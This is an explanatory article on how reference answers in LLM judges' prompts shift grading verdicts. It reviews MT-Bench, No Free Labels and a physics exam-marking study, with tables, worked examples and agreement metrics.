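# How reference answers anchor the verdicts of LLM judges

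## What a reference answer does in a judge's prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually from another model. Researchers use LLM judges where human grading would cost too much and simple text matching would miss correct answers with unexpected wording. The judges score answers on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), compare versions of a model, and supply rewards for training. Many judges' prompts include a reference answer alongside the answer to be graded. A correct reference usually makes grading more accurate, but it can also shift a verdict for reasons unrelated to whether the graded answer is correct. This second effect is called anchoring, after the psychological term for the influence of an initial number on a person's later estimates.

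A judge's prompt has up to four parts: the question, the candidate answer (the one to grade), the reference answer, and the grading instructions. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test set of 23,777 human-written puzzles, uses a typical layout, in which the judge receives the puzzle, a one-line reference, the full human answer that the reference was extracted from as context, and the line stating the candidate's final answer. A language model extracted the reference beforehand and was told not to solve the puzzle itself. A reference that includes the working, such as a proof or a sequence of steps, is called a reference solution. A judge with no reference in its prompt is said to grade blind.

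The judge outputs a verdict (correct or incorrect), a score on a scale, or a preference for one of two candidates, often with a short explanation.

### Three grading tasks

The simplest task is matching a final answer to a key. The judge can skip the candidate's working and only has to recognise whether two results agree. The judge prompt in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), a study of slightly altered school-level puzzles, includes an example where the key has 101/2 and a student who writes "50 and 1/2" or 50.5 should pass.

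To grade a full solution, the judge has to follow the argument as well as check the result, because a correct result can rest on an invalid step and a solution with a wrong result can deserve most of the marks. The judge often works from a marking scheme, which is a list of criteria and their point values based on a reference solution.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two candidate answers. In one prompt from *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge chooses A, B or a tie using criteria that include helpfulness, depth and creativity. The prompt contains no reference answer. Adding one changes the task, because the judge can then prefer whichever candidate is closer to the reference.

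How closely a judge should follow the reference depends on the task. If the reference is an answer key, the judge only has to grade against it. A reference solution, however, may be one of many good answers, so a judge that treats it as the only standard will make mistakes even when the solution is flawless.

### Why a reference helps, and three ways it can mislead

A blind judge, which sees no reference answer, must in effect solve the problem before it can grade. The blind prompt in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supplies a question and a response and asks for a 0 or a 1 "to the best of your knowledge". A model that cannot solve the problem has little knowledge to grade with. With a reference, the judge can compare answers instead, which is usually easier. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that check answers against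 a reference, tested the same judges with and without the reference. Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% of candidates correctly with it and 78.9% without it. The smallest judge, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way. Half the candidates were correct, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model this weak apparently could not even make the comparison.

Comparison has its own weaknesses, and researchers suspect three.

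If the reference is wrong, a judge that faithfully compares answers with it will give a wrong verdict. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had the judge answer each question itself and then grade with its own answer as the reference. Grading improved on questions the judge had answered correctly but got worse on those it had answered wrongly, because it was now comparing candidates that might have been right with a wrong answer.

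A judge may reject an alternative route, meaning a correct method, proof, order of steps or wording that differs from the reference's. This happens in small ways even when the judge only matches final answers. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order from the key or left an algebraic expression unsimplified. A correct proof may differ from the reference in every line.

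A candidate answer can share the reference's vocabulary and structure and still be wrong, or be no better than a rival that looks different. *AI University* (Faghih Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) shows how much resemblance can affect a verdict when the prompt asks the judge to consider it. The team built a tutor for an engineering course by further training an existing model. They then had GPT-4o compare the tutor's answers with the original model's on 465 questions, against a reference. One prompt told the judge to look at wording, structure and choice of examples, and the other told it to look at accuracy and completeness. The tutor won about 43% of comparisons under both prompts, but the original model won 8% under the first and 27% under the second, with the same answers and references. Rewarding resemblance was legitimate there because the researchers wanted a tutor that sounded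 like the course. The worry is that a judge may also reward it when the prompt asks only for correctness.

### The test for anchoring

The judge's verdict is a function $J(q, r, c)$ of the question $q$, the reference $r$ and the candidate $c$, and $J(q, \varnothing, c)$ is the blind verdict, given without a reference. The verdict that the candidate deserves, as established by experts or another independent check, is $y(q, c)$. It does not depend on $r$, just as the validity of a proof does not depend on which other proof the judge sees.

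The test follows from that. Hold $q$ and $c$ fixed, change only $r$, and see whether $J$ moves. If two references lead to opposite verdicts on the same candidate, one of the verdicts must be wrong. The blind verdict then helps to show what the reference did. For marks on a scale, a reference has done harm when

$$|J(q, r, c) - y(q, c)| > |J(q, \varnothing, c) - y(q, c)|,$$

that is, when the mark lies further from the deserved mark with the reference than without it. A reference that moves the mark closer has simply helped.

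*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of who played the Elephant Man in the film. The candidate answer, John Hurt, is correct. Suppose a judge accepts this answer without a reference and with the reference "John Hurt", but rejects it with the false reference "Dwayne Johnson" (one made wrong on purpose). The answer is the same each time, so the false reference caused the rejection.

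*JudgeLM* (2023), which adopted reference-guided grading from the 2023 work on MT-Bench, reports that GPT-4 scored most samples differently when its prompt included a reference. References therefore have a large effect on scores, but independent labels are needed to tell how many of the changes were corrections and how many were new errors.

Researchers also usually change the instructions when they remove the reference, so comparisons with blind grading don't isolate the reference's effect. In VerifyBench, the prompt with a reference includes rules to disregard units and accept equivalent forms, but the blind prompt doesn't. Some of the gap between 95.8% and 78.9% may come from these rules. Researchers can avoid this problem by swapping one reference for another in an otherwise identical prompt. They also need to control for chance variation between runs, and Lee and colleagues set the judge's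 sampling temperature, which governs randomness in the output, to zero.

The reference and the candidate answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. A judge makes a false acceptance when it marks a wrong candidate correct or scores it too high, and a false rejection when it fails a correct candidate or scores it too low.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
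| **Reference right** | False rejection, if the candidate takes an alternative route | False acceptance, if the candidate resembles the reference but contains an error |
| **Reference wrong** | False rejection, if the judge adopts the reference's error | False acceptance, if the candidate makes the same error as the reference |

In the bottom right cell, a judge that trusts the false reference will correctly reject a candidate that is wrong in a different way, but only by luck. An experiment that pairs false references only with unrelated wrong answers would therefore almost entirely miss the danger of trusting a false reference.

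Most references are correct, so it is understandable that a weak judge follows one it cannot check. But when a wrong reference leads the judge to misgrade the candidate, the error still counts as anchoring.

### Anchoring and instructed deference

Many prompts instruct the judge to follow the reference whatever it contains. The VerifyBench prompt tells the judge not to verify the answer itself and to "only refer to the reference answer". A prompt in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reads: "Do not re-solve the question or challenge the reference." The one in *Recitation over Reasoning* includes the line "DO NOT QUESTION THE GROUND TRUTH ANSWER".

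The study takes familiar puzzles and changes a detail so that the familiar answer no longer holds. In one, a boat that goes 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the return takes. If the boat sails, the answer is 12 hours. In the altered version the boat *drifts*, so it covers only 24 km and needs two hours to come back. OpenAI's o1 model still answered 12. The judge, GPT-4o, was prone to the same kind of habit, which is why the prompt puts its order in capitals. Without the order, GPT-4o disputed the puzzle instead of grading the student, even when given the correct answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the prompt in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* and called the instruction vital for the same reason.

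A judge instructed to defer to the reference answer is following its prompt when it fails a correct candidate because the reference is wrong. This is instructed deference. The candidate gets the same wrong verdict that anchoring would produce, but the remedy is for whoever wrote the reference to correct it. Anchoring proper occurs when the judge's task is to decide whether the candidate is correct, with the reference as an aid, and the reference changes the verdict anyway.

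Tests of whether judges obey a reference and tests of anchoring call for opposite scoring when the reference is false. Lee and colleagues use false references to test whether judges follow them, so they define a correct verdict as one that agrees with the reference in the prompt. Under this definition, a judge given "Dwayne Johnson" as its reference should reject "John Hurt", whereas a test for anchoring would count that rejection as an error. A reader who overlooks which definition an experiment uses can draw the opposite conclusion from its result.

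Instructions do not fully control whether a judge follows the reference or its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt that forbade GPT-4o to use outside knowledge "to override the gold target", but the model still sometimes overrode false references. A judge can also override a reference that is not false. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The question was the ambiguous "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the judge accepted an answer that fitted another reading of it. The answer was true according to the judge's parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training as opposed to what its prompt contains.

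Telling a model to *distrust* a reference also works only partly, though the evidence comes from models solving problems rather than judging answers. Wu and colleagues gave models altered puzzles with the correct answers, and average accuracy was 85%, against 28% with no answer supplied. When the prompt stated that the supplied answers were incorrect, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 51%, more than double its unaided 23%. On average, only about a fifth of the responses acknowledged the supplied answer. If judges behave similarly, varying the reference is a better way to detect anchoring than reading their written explanations.

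*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses "anchoring" to mean the influence of earlier scores in a judge's prompt. That effect is related but has a different cause, and the paper's results do not carry over directly to reference answers.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a judge grades 100 candidates, 60 correct and 40 wrong. It accepts 54 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones.

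- The **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong candidates that the judge accepts: 10 out of 40, or 25%.
- The **false rejection rate** is the share of correct candidates that the judge rejects: 6 out of 60, or 10%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge agrees with the true labels on 84 candidates. A judge that accepted 64 at random would agree on about 53, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or about 0.66.

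Accuracy, here 84%, combines both kinds of error, so it can hide a change in their balance. A reference that makes a judge stricter might add four false rejections and remove four false acceptances, leaving accuracy at 84%.

Marks on a scale need other measures. For example, human examiners might give four solutions 9, 6, 4 and 2 points, while the judge gives them 7, 5, 2 and 1.

- The **mean absolute error** is the average distance between the judge's mark and the human one: (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4, or 1.5 points.
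- **Rank correlation** is the degree to which two sets of marks put the candidates in the same order, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Here it is 1. Had the judge swapped the middle two solutions, the common version of the measure, Spearman's, would be 0.8.

The judge in this example marks every solution too low and still has a perfect rank correlation. If a reference solution made a judge uniformly harsher, the rank correlation would not change, but the mean absolute error would.

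## MT-Bench: model-written references and their errors

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning and maths. GPT-4 originally graded the answers, and it graded maths badly, even problems it could solve itself. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by putting a reference answer in the judge's prompt. GPT-4 also wrote the references, and more than a third of them later turned out to be faulty.

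### How candidates misled GPT-4

In one of the team's examples, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is 100 + 90 + 90, or $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295, and judged the $295 answer correct. When the team gave GPT-4 the same question without the candidate answers, it answered $280.

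Another question asks whether bananas must cost more than both apples and oranges if oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. They must, but both candidates answered that this was false. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation, although it answered "True" when asked the question separately.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the candidates' answers had misled the judge. This fits how language models work, since the judge writes its explanation a piece at a time and everything already in the prompt affects what comes next. When GPT-4 added 100, 90 and 90, the prompt already contained "$295", stated confidently. That number came from a candidate, not a reference, but anchoring on references may well have the same cause.

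An obvious remedy is to have the judge solve the problem before grading. The team wrote a chain-of-thought prompt (one that has the judge reason before giving its verdict) with the instruction to "independently solve the user question step-by-step first". This helped, but the judge did not really solve the problems independently. One question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, the number of integers from −14 to 4. One candidate answered 19, and the other found the right range but miscounted 20. GPT-4 had counted 19 when it solved the problem alone, but as the judge it repeated the second candidate's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and marked the first candidate wrong.

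### A reference written in advance

The team then split the work into two calls to GPT-4. The first prompt contained only the question, and the team stored the model's answer. The second prompt asked GPT-4 to judge, and included the stored answer as the reference and an instruction to begin by comparing both candidates with it. In the notation used earlier, the reference *r* is the judge's own answer to *q*, generated without *c* in the prompt, so a candidate's bad arithmetic cannot affect it.

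To compare the prompts, the team had GPT-4 judge the answers of two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten maths questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, which made 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Chain-of-thought | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | 3 of 20 |

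These counts describe a 2023 model, and the evidence was thin even then. The 20 judgments cover only ten questions, and two equally good prompts would often produce counts as far apart as 6 and 3. The drop from 14 is harder to attribute to chance, but the judging criteria also changed. The default prompt asked the judge to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, among other things, while the other two asked only about correctness and helpfulness. Some of the improvement may come from no longer using creativity as a criterion for arithmetic.

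The count also covers only false acceptances, so it would exclude any correct answer that GPT-4 rejected because the reference was wrong.

MT-Bench's judge did need some kind of reference. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores models against known answers, included a small test of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge of competition maths and logic puzzles. With a prompt based on MT-Bench's, the judge made too many errors to be usable. *LiveBench* made an exception for judges that have the true answer, which could "of course" tell whether a candidate was right. MT-Bench's judge had GPT-4's answer, which was sometimes wrong.

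### Fifteen faulty references out of forty

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the references for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, which cover 40 turns in 20 conversations. They found that 15 of the 40 references (37.5%) were either incorrect or had the right final answer but invalid reasoning, which they called inconsistent. At most 15 references therefore had a wrong final answer, and invalid reasoning does little harm if the judge compares only final answers.

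One of the wrong ones concerns a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference gives its area as 0. When one corner is at the origin, the area is half the absolute value of $x_1y_2 - x_2y_1$, where the other two corners are $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|(-1)(3) - (3)(1)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|-6| = 3.$$

A single sign error would turn the −6 into −3 + 3 and make the area 0. A rough sketch rules that out, because a triangle has zero area only if its corners lie on one line, and these corners do not. The two sides that start at the origin meet at a right angle and have lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is half their product, which is 3.

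A judge that follows this reference will fail a candidate who answers 3 and pass one who answers 0. In a pairwise comparison, it will pick the worse answer. This is the case in the bottom row of the earlier table of errors, and it occurs here even though nobody planted a false reference.

GPT-4 both wrote the references and graded with them, so the references were most likely to be wrong on the questions GPT-4 found hard, where it was also least able to notice errors as a judge. A textbook answer key has mistakes too, but there is no reason to expect them to fall on the questions the judge finds hard. Human experts marked only 75% of GPT-4o's answers to these 40 questions correct, so errors on this scale in references from GPT-4, an older model, are not surprising.

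Comparing GPT-4's verdicts with those of human graders would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, excluding ties, and the labellers agreed with one another 81% of the time. For some questions, such as the maths and reasoning ones, labellers could look at a reference solution. If that was the same GPT-4 answer the judge had, the labellers and the judge were relying on a reference with the same mistakes.

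The 15 faulty references affect about a tenth of MT-Bench's 160 graded turns. They may not change the overall score much, but they matter more for the maths and reasoning scores.

### The *No Free Labels* experiment

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the 40 references and then measured how much a judge depends on the reference it gets. They added their own benchmark, BFF-Bench, with 160 questions on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote the questions and reference solutions from scratch, taking about an hour per question.

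One question is about how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease runs for two years from 1 April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. The company has paid $3,000 of this and must record the other $4,875 as owed. The reference solution includes the steps as well as the result.

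Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 candidate answers. Three human graders labelled each one correct, incorrect or "not sure", and had to mark the whole answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed only that they were unsure. That left 1,036 answers for single grading, in which the judge marks one candidate correct or incorrect. The team also made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked the judge which was correct.

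The human labels depend slightly on the human-written reference, because the graders could see it and the guidelines required them to treat it as correct even if they spotted an error. A judge given the same reference therefore has a small advantage in matching the labels. Careful checking of the references limits this bias.

Five of the six models also served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the output format. All five judges date from 2024. The team chose variety over recency because each new candidate model would have needed another round of human grading. Each judge graded everything five times, and the majority verdict counted. In the pairwise task, each judge also saw the answers in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

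Some of the references given to the judges were written by humans, and others were the judge's own answers. People made wrong references by editing the human ones, keeping the style but adding an error that changed the final answer. Random references were correct answers to other questions. Only the reference text differed between these prompts, so no other difference in the prompt affects comparisons between them. Blind grading needed a different prompt.

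The team also tested whether it matters that a human wrote the reference. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, they gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers, which human graders had verified, as references. Agreement with the human graders in single grading on these questions was as follows.

| Reference in the prompt | Cohen's kappa | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | ±0.06 |
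| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 | ±0.07 |
| Random (from another question) | 0.50 | ±0.08 |
| None | 0.46 | ±0.08 |
| Wrong (edited human reference) | 0.21 | ±0.06 |

The margins for the top two rows overlap. GPT-4o's verified answers do nearly as well as human-written references, so most of the benefit of a human-written reference seems to come from its being correct, and the advantage from shared text can't be very large. Krumdick and colleagues therefore advise benchmark builders to have a human check every reference, but not necessarily write it.

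A good reference can make up for a weak judge. With human-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the graders more closely than GPT-4o did with none.

### Why a nearly right reference did more harm than an irrelevant one

The judges did about as well with a random reference as with none. A reference about pension accounts plainly doesn't answer a question about leases, so the judge presumably falls back on solving the problem itself, which works only if it can solve it. On questions that the judge had itself answered wrongly, kappa was 0.22 with no reference and 0.09 with a random one. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the random references may have done some harm on these questions or none.

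A judge is likely to use a wrong reference for comparison because it answers the right question in the right style and most of its steps are valid. Suppose someone edits the lease solution to charge a full year's rent, $10,500, to 2023. A candidate who gives the correct $7,875 now disagrees with the reference, and the judge can find the disagreement without understanding lease accounting. To see that the reference is wrong, the judge would have to redo the calculation and then rely on its own result over the reference it was told to compare with.

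As this would predict, judges given wrong references made many false rejections and few false acceptances. The low number of false acceptances does not show that the judges were reliable, because the editors made up the errors in the references and the candidates were unlikely to make the same ones. The experiment therefore barely tests the case in which candidate and reference share an error.

A judge that always followed the wrong references would reject practically every candidate. If 60 of 100 candidates were correct, it would agree with the human graders only on the 40 incorrect ones. A judge that rejects everything would be expected to agree on 40 by chance, so its kappa would be 0. The judges' kappa was 0.21, which means they still accepted a fair number of correct candidates despite the wrong references.

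Krumdick and colleagues found that most of these acceptances were plain mistakes, in which the judge wrongly described the candidate as agreeing with the reference. Such mistakes can raise kappa, because a correct answer shares most of its text with a lightly edited correct reference and is easy to confuse with it. The kappa of 0.21 therefore probably overstates how discerning the judges were.

In other cases the judge did overrule the reference. One question asked about the differences between annuities and IRAs. An annuity is a contract, usually from an insurer, that pays a regular income, and an IRA is an American retirement savings account with tax advantages. The wrong reference had swapped the two definitions, while Phi-4, the candidate, had defined both correctly. GPT-4o reviewed both texts, wrote that the reference "contains significant inaccuracies" and marked Phi-4's answer correct.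 The team saw this several times, and only with GPT-4o.

The example suggests that a judge is likely to overrule a reference when it contradicts something the judge has memorised. Any model that has learned basic finance can define an IRA, so the swapped definitions contradict what it has learned, but an error in the third line of a calculation contradicts nothing memorised. If that is the reason, judges will tend to catch the crude errors in an answer key and miss the subtle ones. Later experiments on physics exam marking gave false references to frontier models from 2025.

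The prompt told the judge that "the reference answer is always correct", so overruling the reference also went against instructions. The team notes that a judge following this rule should have rejected nearly everything. The fall from 0.69 to 0.21 therefore mixes instructed deference with anchoring, and the experiment cannot separate them.

### When the reference is the judge's own answer

The edited references were artificial, but MT-Bench's method relies on the judge's own answers, which contain natural errors. Krumdick and colleagues had human verdicts on each judge's answers, so they could separate the questions it answered correctly from the rest. The table gives kappa for the pairwise task.

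| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

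All five judges benefited from having their own answers as references on questions they had answered correctly. Zheng and colleagues had found the same benefit, which comes from the judge having a correct solution before the candidates' answers can confuse it. On questions the judges had answered wrongly, their own answers lowered agreement for four of them and left Phi-4 no better than chance. The margins of error are around 0.1, so most of the individual drops could be noise, but none of the five judges improved. Results were more mixed in single grading, where Llama and Qwen did somewhat better with their own wrong answers than with no reference (0.23 against 0.13, and 0.21 against 0.08), while the other three did slightly worse.

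The human-written reference made a much larger difference than any of the above. With it, GPT-4o went from 0.16 to 0.83 on the questions it could not answer. Evidently it could follow a correct solution it could not have produced, which is the main reason to use references.

*Do Before You Judge* found the same dependence with eleven other judges, and its team drew a more favourable conclusion. They recorded three things for each question: whether the judge's own answer was right (*G*), whether its verdict on the candidate was right (*J*), and whether the candidate was right (*A*). They needed *A* because most judges lean towards calling answers correct, and so do well on correct candidates whatever they know. The partial correlation removes its influence:

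$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{GJ}$ is the ordinary correlation between *G* and *J*, and so on. Without a reference, the link between answering and judging was weak, below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With the judge's own answer as the reference, the link rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33. The team recommends the method partly because it lets users pick a judge by its score on ordinary question-answering tests.

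But copied errors would also produce a stronger link. Suppose a judge faithfully compares each candidate answer with its own. If the candidate is right, the judge will accept it when its own answer is right and reject it when its own answer is wrong, so *J* always equals *G*. If the candidate is wrong, the judge will reject it unless both made the same error. Whether grading improves overall therefore depends on how often the judge's own answers are right. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the method beat ordinary chain-of-thought grading only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly, and the team expects this threshold to vary between datasets.

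Unlike the prompt in *No Free Labels*, theirs told the judge to solve the question again from scratch and compare the result with both the reference and the candidate answer. This gives the judge a chance to catch a slip in its first attempt, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will probably make the same error again.

A judge's own references are also a problem when it grades its own answers, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench, because the answers and references are then likely to share errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that, with every type of reference, judges had a higher false acceptance rate on average for their own answers than for other models'. The gap was especially large when the judge used its own reference or none, and smaller with human-written references. The team warns that even verified self-written references may increase this bias.

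How much of this applies to current judges depends on how often they meet questions they cannot answer. A newer model would know more of the finance in BFF-Bench and need the reference less. But newer judges are still far from reliable on harder marking. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared their marks with experts' marks on students' maths answers, and no judge matched the expert's mark exactly more than 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the answers and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. In the cases of greatest disagreement, the most common fault was leniency, with judges giving partial credit for reasoning that was not there, so missing knowledge does not explain all of these errors.

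### Do judges only measure similarity?

There is some reason to suspect that a judge with a reference simply picks the candidate that looks most like it. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied LLM judges on maths problems and found that they tended to favour the stronger model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Simple features of the text, such as which parts of speech it used, were enough to predict 70–75% of the verdicts. This does not prove that the judges relied on such features, since better answers may also be written differently, but it shows how closely verdicts can track style.

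Krumdick and colleagues tested the idea by building graders that measure only similarity. Given two candidate answers, these graders choose the one closer to the human-written reference. Some count the words and phrases an answer shares with the reference, using standard measures from machine translation and summarisation (BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR). Others use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measure the angle between the answer's list and the reference's.

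In the paper's first version, the best embedding model reached a kappa of 0.38 and the best LLM judge 0.87. Chance agreement is one half when choosing between two candidates, so these kappas correspond to picking the right one in 69% and about 94% of pairs. The 2026 revision reports somewhat different figures for the judges, but with a human-written reference, even the worst judge still beat the best of these baselines. Without a reference, some judges did no better than the word-counting measures.

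So a judge with a good reference does much more than check whether an answer generally resembles it. The results with wrong references also support this. An edited solution keeps the style and most of the wording of the original, so a measure of overall similarity would hardly change, yet the judges' agreement with the human graders fell by more than two thirds. The judges must have been responding to the specific figures and claims that the editors had altered, which is what a judge should do when the reference is right.

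This rules out the crude version of the sceptic's claim, but not a milder one in which resemblance to the reference decides between candidates of similar quality. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, from two different models, and the difference in quality was often large enough to make the choice fairly easy. A harder test would pair a correct answer that looks nothing like the reference with a wrong one that closely resembles it.

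## Physics exam marking with correct and false solutions

The judges in *No Free Labels* were models from 2024 that could only call an answer correct or incorrect. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues at Durham University (2026) gave newer models a similar test on physics questions, where an answer can earn part of the marks. They also had models mark essays and plots, but gave the models false solutions only for structured questions, which ask for a definite result or explanation.

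### Three ways of marking 1,151 answers

The questions come from published sources: 350 from GCSE papers (taken in England at about age 16), 370 from A-level papers (taken at about 18), and 431 from university textbooks. Most questions are worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the candidate answers. The team chose these older models because current ones get nearly everything right, which would leave few wrong answers for a judge to catch. Three human markers marked each answer, and their majority vote was used as the standard. It gave 652 of the answers full marks.

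The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Each marked all the answers blind, then with the official solution, and then with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by changing the official ones in one of five ways:

- a factor-of-ten error
- a flipped sign
- a non-zero value in place of zero
- a different multiple-choice option
- double the main numerical value

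The new answer had to differ clearly from the correct one, but the formatting stayed the same. The prompt was identical for correct and false solutions. Chance variation was small. When the team ran DeepSeek's marking five times, about nine in ten answers got the same mark every time.

### Why rank order survived

The team measured error as a fraction of the marks available. If $m_i$ is the judge's mark for answer $i$, $h_i$ the human mark and $M_i$ the maximum, the fractional error over $N$ answers is

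$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|m_i - h_i|}{M_i}.$$

An error of one mark on a two-mark question counts as 0.5. The table gives this error and Spearman's rank correlation with the human marks. The committee's mark is the average of the five judges' marks.

| Judge | Error: blind | Correct solution | False solution | Rank correlation: blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
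| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The correct solution reduced every judge's error, and the false one raised it well above the blind level. The average human marker's error was 0.051, which is an underestimate because each marker's own vote counted toward the majority.

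Judges that were good at blind marking did not always mark well when given false solutions. Gemini had the lowest blind error and did best with false solutions, but Grok was second best at blind marking and worst with false solutions. Grok also improved the least when given correct solutions.

The committee's error was nearly four times as high with false solutions as with correct ones, yet its rank correlation fell only from 0.885 to 0.772. This can happen because a judge that follows a false solution rejects correct answers but still rejects most wrong ones, which rarely match the false solution. Suppose there are ten one-mark answers, six correct and four wrong, and the judge rejects three of the correct ones and all the wrong ones. Its fractional error is 0.3, but no wrong answer ranks above a correct one and the rank correlation is still 0.53. Averaging the judges' marks also helps preserve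 the ranking. A correct answer that four of the five judges reject still gets 0.2 from the committee, more than a wrong answer that all five reject.

This offers little reassurance about marking a class's exam. The 1,151 answers are to different questions, each with its own solution, so the correlation compares answers across questions. In an exam, many students answer the same question, and the judge has one solution for all of them. If that solution is wrong, a judge that follows it would give no marks to the students who are right and full marks to any who made the same mistake as the solution, reversing the ranking on that question.

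### What a correct solution fixes

The team looked closely at the answers on which all five judges agreed with one another and completely contradicted the human mark.

| Unanimous error | Blind | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance: judges give full marks, humans give zero | 13 | 2 |
| False rejection: judges give zero, humans give full marks | 9 | 12 |

The 13 false acceptances were all one-mark numerical questions with plausible answers. In one, the candidate had to calculate how much water evaporates from a man who eats 3,000 kcal of food in a day and loses half of that energy through evaporation. The official answer is 2.59 kg and the candidate's was 2.76 kg. The official figure fits the energy needed to evaporate water at body temperature, while the candidate's is close to what the value for boiling water would give. A blind judge has to know which value to use and redo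 the calculation, while a judge with the solution only has to compare the two answers.

Not all 13 were clear mistakes by the judges. Another question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28.0 m by 8.5 m and 1.8 m deep. The candidate worked out the force from the water alone:

$$1000 \times 9.8 \times 1.8 \times 28.0 \times 8.5 \approx 4.2 \times 10^6 \text{ N}.$$

The official answer is 2.8 × 10⁷ N because it includes the air pressing down on the water, but a physicist could defend either reading of "total force". The human markers also had the official solutions, which would explain why they gave the candidate zero. Some of the fall from 13 to 2 may therefore come from judges and humans using the same solutions, rather than from judges getting better at physics.

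One of the two remaining false acceptances was on a question about the force produced by pushing a cork into a full jug of wine. The candidate's answer was about 5,882 N and the official one 5,760 N. The team considers the candidate's derivation wrong, but the numbers differ by only 2%, so the judges may have treated the difference as rounding. The other was on a question about how to compare a hot water bottle fairly with a heated seed pack. The official solution gives sample answers, such as heating both in the same microwave for the same time, but does not show how precise an answer has to be, and the judges accepted a vague one.

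In a false rejection, the judge fails to recognise a correct answer. One question asks how much longer a 100.0 m soccer field is than a 100.0 yd American football field. A hundred metres is 109.361 yards, so the candidate answered 9.361 yards. The official solution rounds this to 9.4, and all five judges gave the candidate zero.

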